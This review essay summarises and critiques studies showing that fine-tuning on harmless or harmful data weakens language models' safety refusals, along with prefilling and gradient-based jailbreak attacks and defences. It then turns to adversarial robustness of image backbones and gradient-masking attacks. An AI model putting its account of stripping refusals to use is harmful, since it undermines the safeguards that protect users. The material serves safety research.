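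In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. The share with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, had slightly smaller effects. The Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings. A higher learning rate with smaller batches generally did more damage.

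### What later work confirmed and limited

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 examples can be enough to weaken a model. The researchers trained two newer models on Alpaca for five epochs, which is only 25 weight updates for full fine-tuning on 100 examples. Each table cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered, then its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

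| Model | Weights updated | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 6.2% / 68.6% | 75.4% / 55.0% | 71.2% / 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2% / 68.6% | 2.4% / 68.2% | 44.8% / 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 7.3% / 74.3% | 63.6% / 69.7% | 57.9% / 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3% / 74.3% | 4.5% / 74.2% | 9.1% / 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning also seriously damaged Llama's general ability. Its MMLU score of 28.0 percent is little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, and few developers would keep such a model. The Llama model trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because its MMLU score still looks normal but it answers almost half of the harmful requests.

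Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on about 10,000 refusals, after which it answered none of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on 100 examples from the Alpaca dataset then raised the share it answered to 59.6 percent.

Fine-tuning weakens some models much less than others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B on the same three tasks. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 23.4 percent after training on dialogue summaries, but only to 3.3 percent after training on school mathematics. Gemma's rate stayed below 3 percent whichever task it was trained on.

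OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also have changed since 2023. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The service logged a check against OpenAI's usage policies before releasing the model, and they suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself.

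In a University of New South Wales study, *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) fine-tuned language models on about 57,000 messages from the internet written by drunk people. The fine-tuned Llama-2 complied with 51 percent of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, Llama-3 with 63 percent, Mistral with 74 percent and GPT-4 with 41 percent. The tables of results leave out the unmodified models, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning increased compliance.

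Drunkenness may not be the main cause of the effect. When Shetty and colleagues trained the three open models on ordinary dialogue with added typing errors, the rates were 40, 50 and 85 percent. They conclude that surface style alone does not explain the effect, but the typing errors did more damage than the drunk messages on Mistral, and the differences on the other two models are small for a test of 100 requests. Removing the toxic messages from the training data did not eliminate the effect.

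### Accidental Vulnerability

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which properties of a dataset make a fine-tuned model easier to attack. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on six question-and-answer datasets and stopped each run when the training loss reached 1.3, so that the models would be comparable. Two of the datasets contain harmful answers and come from earlier work on latent adversarial training and circuit breakers.

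They attacked each model with three gradient-based searches for adversarial prompts: the usual suffix search, AutoPrompt and PEZ. Each attack had five attempts at each of 80 HarmBench requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Suffix search | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 18.8% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
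| Law | 500 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| Harmful (latent training) | 4,948 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Harmful (circuit breakers) | 4,994 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 61.7% |

Pandey and colleagues report that the legal and cybersecurity data increased vulnerability, but the increase of 2.9 points amounts to seven more successes in 240 tests, which could easily be chance. On 400 plain HarmBench requests, the success rate was 17.0 percent before fine-tuning and at most 17.75 percent after fine-tuning on any of the four harmless datasets. When Pandey and colleagues repeated the PEZ attack on Qwen and Falcon models, fine-tuning on harmless data added at most 1.2 points to the success rate.

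They then computed 13 features of each dataset. For prompts and responses separately, they measured length, readability, sentiment, toxicity and lexical diversity (the number of different words divided by the total number). For the other three, they measured how similar each prompt's embedding was to its response's, using cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and KL divergence.

Six features had a significant Spearman correlation with attack success, while readability and the similarity measures did not. To test for causes, they used mediation analysis, which divides a feature's effect into a part that passes through some intermediate change and a direct remainder. The intermediate change here was drift in the model's internal representation h of its input, measured every 50 training steps:

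$$\Delta_{\cos}(t)=1-\frac{h_t\cdot h_{t-50}}{\|h_t\|\,\|h_{t-50}\|}$$

An asterisk marks an effect that they found statistically significant.

| Feature | Correlation with attack success | Effect through drift | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.71* | Not listed | Not listed |
| Prompt length | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.12 |
| Prompt toxicity | 0.71* | 0.82* | 0.06 |
| Response toxicity | 0.70* | 0.10* | 0.84 |
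| Prompt sentiment | −0.66* | −0.59 | −0.01 |
| Prompt lexical diversity | 0.61* | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Response lexical diversity | −0.71* | −0.89* | 0.12 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that toxic prompts make a model vulnerable by increasing drift, that toxic responses do so directly, and that varied wording in responses may protect a model.

Six datasets are too few to support these claims. The reported p-values match a sample of 18, which treats three attacks on each of six models as independent observations. But the features describe the datasets, so the sample size is six. At that size, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and none of the reported correlations does.

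The two harmful datasets also produce nearly all of the variation in attack success. Their prompts and responses are more toxic than those of the other datasets, and their responses are longer, averaging 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 56 for Alpaca. Any property that sets these two datasets apart will correlate with attack success, even if it has no effect on it. Lexical diversity is a likely example, since longer texts repeat more words.

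The mediation analysis has further problems. It measures vulnerability with a different attack, which alters embeddings and succeeded 62.5 percent of the time before fine-tuning. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 70.0 percent of the time on the cybersecurity model and 68.8 percent on the model trained on the circuit-breaker data, so it hardly distinguishes harmless from harmful data. The supposed direct effect of toxic responses is not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

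The experiment does support the claim that fine-tuning on harmful answers weakens a model greatly, while fine-tuning on four harmless datasets did little damage under LoRA with early stopping. One could test the effect of a feature such as response length by shortening the answers in a single dataset and leaving everything else the same.

### Why refusals weaken

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that safety training affects only a small share of the weights and that fine-tuning quickly pulls a model back towards its pretraining. Three other explanations have more direct evidence.

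The first few tokens of a response seem to matter most to whether a model refuses a harmful request. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to such requests with one of two stock refusals. The pretrained version of Llama-2, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of them, but only 2.1 percent when Qi, Panda and colleagues forced it to begin with a refusal. They also found that safety training had changed the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of harmful answers far more than for later ones. When they wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for the safety-trained model, it answered harmfully 42.1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning may therefore need to change only how a model begins its answers to weaken its safety.

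If so, teaching a model to refuse later in its answer should help. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 to refuse 256 harmful requests, with about half of the refusals coming after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The five-token attack then succeeded 2.8 percent of the time, and the model lost less safety in later benign fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages can also extend the effect. It made unsafe tokens less likely throughout the response, with about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO.

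Another explanation is that the harmless data overlaps with examples of harmful compliance. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues found that examples containing lists or mathematics did the most damage. To test whether overlap is necessary, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least overlap still raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for 100 random ones. Overlap seems to make the damage worse, but avoiding it does not prevent the damage. The similarity measures in *Accidental Vulnerability* do not test this explanation, because they compare prompts with their own responses, not harmless data with harmful data.

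The answers in the fine-tuning data affect how much damage fine-tuning does. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had a one-billion-parameter Llama model write its own answers. Fine-tuning the model on these did far less damage than fine-tuning it on the original answers. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from new content or formatting rather than from the mechanics of training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) similarly treats the loss of refusals as a case of forgetting.

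The third explanation is that fine-tuning shifts the model's internal features. This shift could destroy the features that detect harm, or only their influence on the answer. Guo and colleagues converted each layer's activations into predictions of the first output token. After benign fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. This suggests that the model still detects harmful requests.

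Their attempt to locate the change is less convincing. Copying the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusing. But the model does almost nothing after the last layer except convert activations to token probabilities, so the copy would restore most of the preference wherever the change had occurred. They also found that the final layer's sharpness (how strongly small changes to its weights affect the probability of a refusal) rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Sharpness is measured using gradients on refusals, and these gradients tend to grow as refusals become less likely, so the rise may be partly a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

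### The effect of the seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination, but the exact increase is uncertain. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly complied with 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. Part of this gap comes from sampling the responses at random, and repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. A remedy that appears to lower harmfulness by five points in one run may therefore have had no effect.

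The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the plain pretrained versions. If those versions were used, some of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions, though the differences between seeds would still matter.

Guo and colleagues averaged over two seeds, and their largest effects are far bigger than the variation Fraser and colleagues measured. The differences of one to three points that *Accidental Vulnerability* reports for harmless data are not much bigger than that variation.

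### Remedies during fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to the data lowered the rate to 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1 percent respectively, so 1,000 examples helped no more than 250. Guo and colleagues instead trained on safety examples after fine-tuning. Ten examples brought the rate to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so in a model fine-tuned on 5,000. They tested the repaired models on general benchmarks such as MMLU, which would not detect whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

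A developer can also change the prompt. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues proposed fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use, so that the model does not learn its new behaviour in the presence of that prompt. Guo and colleagues tested a cruder change that also does not alter the weights, forcing every answer to begin with an apology. This lowered harmful answers after fine-tuning from 59.6 to 2.1 percent for the Llama model with about 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent for a version with only 256. The result is evidence that the model can still refuse, but the method is not a practical remedy because an apology before every answer would make an assistant useless.

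Qi, Panda and colleagues protected the opening tokens through the loss. For a training answer y to prompt x, they minimise

$$-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where π_aligned is the model before fine-tuning. If training has made a token r times as likely as it was originally, this loss multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by 2/(1 + r^β). They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as before, its gradient shrinks to 48 percent of normal if it comes first, 2 percent if it is one of the next four, and 89 percent if it comes later. The model can therefore keep learning the task but can't easily change how its answers begin.

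The table shows the results for Llama-2, which answered 1.5 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary loss | Harmful answers, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary / constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 / 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 / 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 / 37.4 |

The constraint works well on the first two tasks, with little loss of performance. On mathematics, it lowers accuracy by 4.3 points while preventing only a very small loss of safety.

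Limiting which weights change also helps, at least with little data. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the LoRA versions of Llama and Qwen answered slightly fewer harmful requests than before. This may be partly because LoRA changed the models less overall, and Guo and colleagues did not measure how well each version had learned from Alpaca. With more data the protection can fail, as it did for Llama at 5,000 examples. Fraser and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and harmfulness still rose in all their open models.

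## Comparisons of many released image models

Developers usually choose a backbone that others have already released. Researchers can study this choice by downloading many backbones, fine-tuning them the same way, attacking the resulting classifiers and comparing the scores. This requires no new pretraining, so one team can cover far more models than the AdvXL or ΔCLIP experiments did.

Released backbones differ in several ways at once, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. For example, a convolutional network trained on 14 million labelled images and a transformer trained on two billion captioned images differ in architecture, data and objective, so a gap in their scores can't be attributed to any one of these. Comparing only pairs that share an architecture and a dataset partly solves this problem. Several published conclusions rest on averages over whole groups of models, and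 some of them change when such pairs are compared instead.

### Forty backbones

The largest comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which covers 40 backbones with 5 million to 90 million parameters. Of these, 26 had ordinary supervised pretraining and five had adversarial pretraining on ImageNet. Four learned from unlabeled images, three from captioned images, and two from captioned images and then labels.

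The team fine-tuned the models on six datasets with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each, using attacks with a budget of 4/255. They limited the search for good training settings to 140 minutes of computing per configuration, so they tried fewer settings for large networks. They appear to have tested each image against only one of AutoAttack's four attacks instead of all four, so the accuracies are probably higher than under the standard test.

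After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, had the highest Borda score, with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k) and the TRADES loss. Its sum score was 19.8 out of 30, an average accuracy of 66 percent. The best adversarially pretrained backbone came ninth. With only five epochs of full fine-tuning, or with linear probing, adversarially pretrained backbones took the top three places. The team concludes that robust pretraining is best when fine-tuning is limited but loses its advantage with enough compute.

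With batches of about 1,000 images, the short five-epoch runs included only about five weight updates on the flower dataset and 35 on Stanford Cars. The best sum score was 7.7 after five epochs and 9.1 with linear probing, so few of these classifiers would be useful.

The Borda score can also mislead when most models do badly. Under linear probing with TRADES, the small network EfficientNet-B0 ranks tenth out of 80 configurations, even though its sum score is 0.54 and random guessing would score about 0.55. This is probably because a classifier that gives the same answer for every image still gets a few right under attack, while a more useful classifier may get none right.

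Five of the architectures are available with either ordinary or adversarial pretraining on ImageNet. The table lists their sum scores with TRADES, first for ordinary and then for adversarial pretraining.

| Backbone | Full, 50 epochs | Full, 5 epochs | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.4 / 16.6 | 6.4 / 3.4 | 5.6 / 3.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 15.6 / 14.7 | 5.5 / 6.1 | 4.4 / 7.6 |
| ViT-B | 12.5 / 9.3 | 4.2 / 2.9 | 4.3 / 1.7 |
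| DeiT-S | 6.9 / 13.2 | 5.4 / 1.2 | 3.0 / 7.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.9 / 9.8 | 3.3 / 4.3 | 3.1 / 5.0 |

By this measure, adversarial pretraining has no consistent advantage under any protocol. The Borda score favours it in all five pairs after five epochs and in four of five under linear probing, probably because adversarially pretrained backbones keep some accuracy under attack when others fall to zero. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't mean the classifiers work well overall. The low linear-probing scores of the two large robust backbones are suspicious, since a robust ConvNeXt-B should not do much worse than its smaller version. Their output layers may have needed more training or better settings.

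The attack budget stayed fixed throughout fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues found that gradually raising the budget helps ordinary backbones and can hurt the robust accuracy of adversarially pretrained ones. The ordinary backbones might therefore have ranked even higher if the budget had been raised gradually.

### The loss, and whether to switch it

After long full fine-tuning, the top ten models were all trained with TRADES. The top-ranked ConvNeXt-B scored 19.8 with TRADES and 16.0 with standard adversarial training. The advantage of TRADES was larger for bigger networks. It appeared for convolutional networks and for hybrids of convolution and attention, but not for pure attention networks.

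Part of the lead may come from accuracy on non-adversarial images. Two of the five test conditions in the sum and Borda scores use such images, one with unaltered images and the other with common corruptions such as blur. The team also set the TRADES weight β to 1, a fairly low value that favours clean accuracy.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also reports that developers can benefit from switching losses between pretraining and fine-tuning. Among the adversarially pretrained backbones, the best configuration used a different loss from pretraining on five of the six datasets, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.041 for this. Each backbone was tested equally often with both losses, so the natural comparison is a fair coin. The chance of at least five heads in six tosses is

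$$\frac{\binom{6}{5}+\binom{6}{6}}{2^6}=\frac{7}{64}\approx0.109$$

which is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. A value of 0.041 would be right if the chance of a switch were 40 percent. A second test in the paper, which compares all the switched and unswitched configurations, gives p = 0.42.

A bigger problem is that all five robust backbones were pretrained with standard adversarial training, so "switching" losses always meant fine-tuning with TRADES. TRADES also did better with most ordinary backbones, which had no robust loss to switch from. In the five matched pairs, it raised the sum score by an average of 1.7 points with adversarial pretraining and 0.8 points with ordinary pretraining. That difference could easily be chance, because the effect ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 4.1. Testing the effect of switching would require backbones pretrained with TRADES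 and then fine-tuned with each loss.

### Convolution and attention

Early studies often found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that many of these studies compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. According to the review of earlier work in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), transformers have no inherent advantage when both are trained the same way.

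In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a convolutional network did best on every one of the six datasets. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, a plain transformer of about the same size, come with several of the same kinds of pretraining. These are their sum scores after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES:

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 16.4 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet-22k labels | 19.8 | 9.2 |
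| ImageNet-22k labels, then ImageNet labels | 17.0 | 7.8 |
| Captioned web images | 19.4 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet labels, adversarial | 16.6 | 9.3 |

ConvNeXt-B has the highest score in every row by a wide margin, but convolution may not be the reason. Swin-B, a transformer that applies attention within small windows, scored 18.1 with the pretraining in the third row, higher than ConvNeXt-B. Other convolutional networks did much worse than ConvNeXt. The best of them, an adversarially pretrained ResNet-50, ranked 36th, and EfficientNet-B0 came last. The results are good evidence for choosing ConvNeXt over a plain ViT when there are only a few thousand training images, but much weaker evidence about convolution in general.

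The effect of architecture also depends on the pretraining objective. Çağatan and colleagues compared two self-supervised methods, DINO and MoCoV3, each on a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, without adversarial training. DINO's average accuracy under attack was higher with the transformer than with the ResNet-50 (41.7 versus 34.2 percent), while MoCoV3's was lower (28.5 versus 40.5 percent).

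These averages include some attacks that don't seem to work properly on transformers. Three versions of one attack, which the team had adapted from convolutional networks, lowered the transformers' accuracy by less than one point. Another reduced every transformer's accuracy to exactly 0.1 percent, the accuracy of random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But the pattern is the same under PGD alone with a very small budget. Switching to a transformer raised DINO's accuracy from 25.7 to 51.0 percent and lowered MoCoV3's from 42.4 to 33.4 percent.

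*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It measures how much a model relies on different spatial frequencies in an image, from broad shapes to fine detail, and finds that transformers tend to use more robust features than convolutional networks. It finds no correlation between robustness and parameter count. Because this method describes what ordinary models rely on, the finding does not directly conflict with results from adversarial fine-tuning.

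### Returns to size

Large backbones did best on average in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* after long full fine-tuning, although a hybrid called CoaT with fewer than 10 million parameters tied for 18th place. For each kind of pretraining, the team calculated the return to size as

$$\frac{L-M}{(L+M)/2}$$

where L is the average Borda score of the large backbones (80 to 90 million parameters) and M that of the medium ones (25 to 30 million). The return was 12 percent for adversarial pretraining, 43 percent for supervised pretraining and 80 percent for self-supervised pretraining on images alone. They suggest that making adversarially pretrained models larger may bring only limited gains.

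The 80 percent figure depends on a labelling error. The ranking table lists the DINO version of ViT-B as medium, but the paper's list of backbones classifies it as large. This model was among the worst performers, so it pulled down the medium average. Moving it to the large group lowers the figure to about 43 percent, the same as for supervised pretraining.

The 12 percent figure compares different architectures. The medium group of adversarially pretrained models consists of a ConvNeXt-T, a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50, while the large group has a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B that did poorly. ConvNeXt is available in both sizes with the same kinds of pretraining, which allows a more direct comparison of sum scores with TRADES:

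| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-T (medium) | ConvNeXt-B (large) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 15.6 | 16.4 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet labels, adversarial | 14.7 | 16.6 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-22k labels | 15.1 | 19.8 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-22k labels, then ImageNet labels | 16.5 | 17.0 | 0.5 |

With the same pretraining images, increasing ConvNeXt's size improved robustness more after adversarial pretraining than after ordinary pretraining, the opposite of the pattern in the group averages. The largest gain came with the larger dataset. In the AdvXL experiments, larger models also benefited more when there was more data. But most of that gain disappeared when the backbones had further ordinary training on ImageNet, so the amount of data is not the only thing that matters.

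The comparison includes models only up to 90 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the biggest AdvXL model, so it provides little evidence about the largest models.

### Self-supervised and supervised pretraining

Çağatan and colleagues controlled more variables in their comparison of seven self-supervised backbones with a supervised one. All eight are ResNet-50s pretrained on the same ImageNet images, and only the supervised model used the labels. None had adversarial training. For classification, each model's score is its average accuracy over 34 attacks. Eighteen compute a separate perturbation for each image, and the other 16 are universal attacks, which add one fixed perturbation to every image.

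The table compares the supervised model's scores with the range of scores from the seven self-supervised models. The scores are accuracy for classification, mIoU for segmentation and mAP for detection, all measured under attack. The backbone was frozen except where noted.

| Test | Supervised | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34.5 | 32.1 to 40.5 |
| Nine other classification datasets | 31.2 | 32.4 to 40.3 |
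| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 16.5 | 18.8 to 20.5 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 16.1 | 10.1 to 16.8 |
| Detection, people | 18.0 | 13.1 to 22.1 |
| Detection, people, backbone also trained | 9.9 | 14.6 to 22.7 |
| Detection, COCO | 12.3 | 12.8 to 18.8 |

The paper states that self-supervised models are consistently more robust on ImageNet, but three of the seven (DINO, SimCLR and SwAV) have lower accuracy under attack than the supervised model. DINO's result agrees with an earlier finding, cited in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), that DINO has no advantage over supervised training against adversarial examples in classification. The claim has better support on the other nine datasets, where all seven self-supervised models score higher than the supervised model after linear probing.

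For segmentation and detection, Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the advantage shrinks and that the parts added for each task may matter more than the backbone. The results are more mixed than this suggests, because the supervised model is the worst of the eight in two of the three detection tests but has the smallest percentage drop in score on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Similar drops across models also do not show that the attack works mainly through the added parts. Two of the segmentation attacks brought every model's mIoU on Pascal VOC below 1, which is too low to show any benefit from a better backbone.

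The ImageNet averages have the same problem. At the larger of two PGD budgets, apparently 1/255, the supervised model kept 0.4 percent accuracy and no self-supervised model kept more than 1.5 percent, so none of these backbones would be safe to use without further defence. Nearly all of the differences between the models' averages come from weaker attacks, including one that changes a single pixel.

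Çağatan and colleagues ranked models by how much accuracy they lost under attack, then compared the ranking on ImageNet with the rankings on the other datasets. With linear probing, the rank correlation was 0.93 over all attacks. With full fine-tuning, it was 0.88 for universal attacks but only 0.12 for attacks computed separately for each image. A developer who plans to update all the weights therefore can't rely on an ImageNet test to predict which backbone will best resist per-image attacks.

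On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning even reversed the order of the models under a single-step gradient attack. With linear probing, the supervised model had the highest accuracy (42.8 percent) and SwAV the lowest (19.4 percent). After full fine-tuning, SwAV was best at 79.9 percent and the supervised model worst at 62.3 percent. Single-step attacks are unreliable, though. A working attack can't become weaker when its budget grows, but quadrupling this attack's budget raised accuracy with linear probing for most of the models, including from 33 to 54 percent for one called Barlow Twins.

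MoCoV3's average accuracy under attack was 40.5 percent, up from 32.4 percent for MoCoV2. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the improvement to an extra prediction network used during pretraining and to larger batches, but MoCoV3's clean accuracy was also about seven points higher. Their supplementary results include a MoCoV3 checkpoint saved after 100 epochs instead of 1,000, whose clean accuracy is within about a point of MoCoV2's. That checkpoint's accuracy under attack is 35.7 percent, which is less than half of the improvement.

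*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also compares pretraining methods with the same architecture and images, but after adversarial fine-tuning. With ViT-B, ImageNet and TRADES, the sum score was 12.5 for supervised pretraining, 10.9 for MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, and 5.3 for DINO. Pretraining on captions scored higher than pretraining on labels for this architecture, but it used far more images. Self-supervised pretraining can therefore help when a developer freezes an ordinary backbone, yet be the worse choice for full adversarial fine-tuning. Kowalczuk and colleagues add that adversarial fine-tuning methods tested only on classification can make encoders worse at other tasks, both with and without an attack.

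### A small study with weak attacks

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 on four sets of small images, without adversarial training. They conclude that the best model depends on the dataset. For example, ResNet-50 did best on the CIFAR datasets, and MobileNet-V2 did best on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

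The attacks were probably too weak to support a ranking. The largest budget was 0.5, which is enough to turn any image with pixel values between 0 and 1 into uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing at that budget. Yet MobileNet's lowest accuracy on MNIST under PGD was 69.6 percent. DenseNet's results for random noise and for a single-step gradient attack are also identical to two decimal places on two of the datasets, which suggests a mistake in the tests or the tables.

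### Seven ways to fine-tune one backbone

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods instead of backbones. They produced 231 models from a single ViT-B, pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, using seven ordinary fine-tuning methods. Any robustness therefore had to come from the backbone or be an unintended effect of fine-tuning.

The comparison covered full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA, and four more methods that update few weights. BitFit changes only the bias terms. Adapters are small networks added between the existing layers, and Compacter is a compressed version of them. IA³ learns factors that rescale the activations.

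Across the methods, robust accuracy followed the same pattern as on Caltech-256, rising to a peak within the first three epochs and then falling. The rise is expected because a new output layer initially misclassifies almost every image, and a model can't be robust on images it misclassifies. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the model learning features that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness was least steep on CIFAR-10 and much steeper on datasets with many similar classes, such as bird species.

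The table gives the area under each method's accuracy-robustness frontier, under PGD with a budget of 1/255. Higher is better.

| Dataset | BitFit | Compacter | LoRA | IA³ | Adapters | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | **0.21** | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | **0.10** | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | **0.34** | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
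| CUB-200 | 0.14 | **0.15** | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | **0.09** | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit is best for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. The first half of this is well supported, but on the three harder datasets Compacter beats BitFit by only 0.01 each time. BitFit is therefore the safer choice in these results, since it is never far behind, while Compacter does less than half as well on CIFAR-10. (The paper's abstract says that Compacter was 57.5 percent above average on Caltech-256. According to the table, that figure belongs to Stanford Dogs, and the one for Caltech-256 is 24 percent.)

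They also offer a mathematical reason why updating more weights should make a model more vulnerable. Suppose an input has d weakly predictive features, each with an average of η in the direction of the right class and noise of variance 1. The pretrained classifier gives every feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They derive that 99 percent accuracy requires

$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

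A larger k would then let the model reach high accuracy with weaker features, which an attacker can overturn more easily. But the derivation treats the noise in the old and new contributions of a feature as independent, when it is the same noise counted twice. The correct condition is

$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

When k equals d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes no predictions, and the corrected condition is the same as without fine-tuning. The calculation therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be more vulnerable, and the experiments don't show a simple pattern either. Linear probing, which updates no backbone weights, has a lower score than full fine-tuning on all five datasets.

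Li and colleagues also tested changes of style, for example by fine-tuning on photographs and testing on sketches. Accuracy on the new style rose, levelled off, and later declined only slightly. A developer who checks a model only against natural changes like these could miss the loss of adversarial robustness during fine-tuning.

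## Tests of whether reported effects hold up

A training choice can look better than it is if the attack is too weak to find the model's mistakes, if two models differ by chance, or if the judge that scores a language model's answers is wrong. Researchers have measured all three problems, and each can be as large as many of the reported effects.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

PGD needs a gradient that points towards the model's mistakes. Gradient masking occurs when a model lacks such a gradient but small changes can still fool it. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changing a pixel by 8 on the 0–255 scale can push almost any value over a rounding threshold, so an attacker limited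 to 8/255 per pixel can still change most of what the classifier receives.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around this. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the attacker rounds as usual but computes the gradient as if g returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The approximation is inexact, but over many steps it is good enough to find adversarial examples. Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

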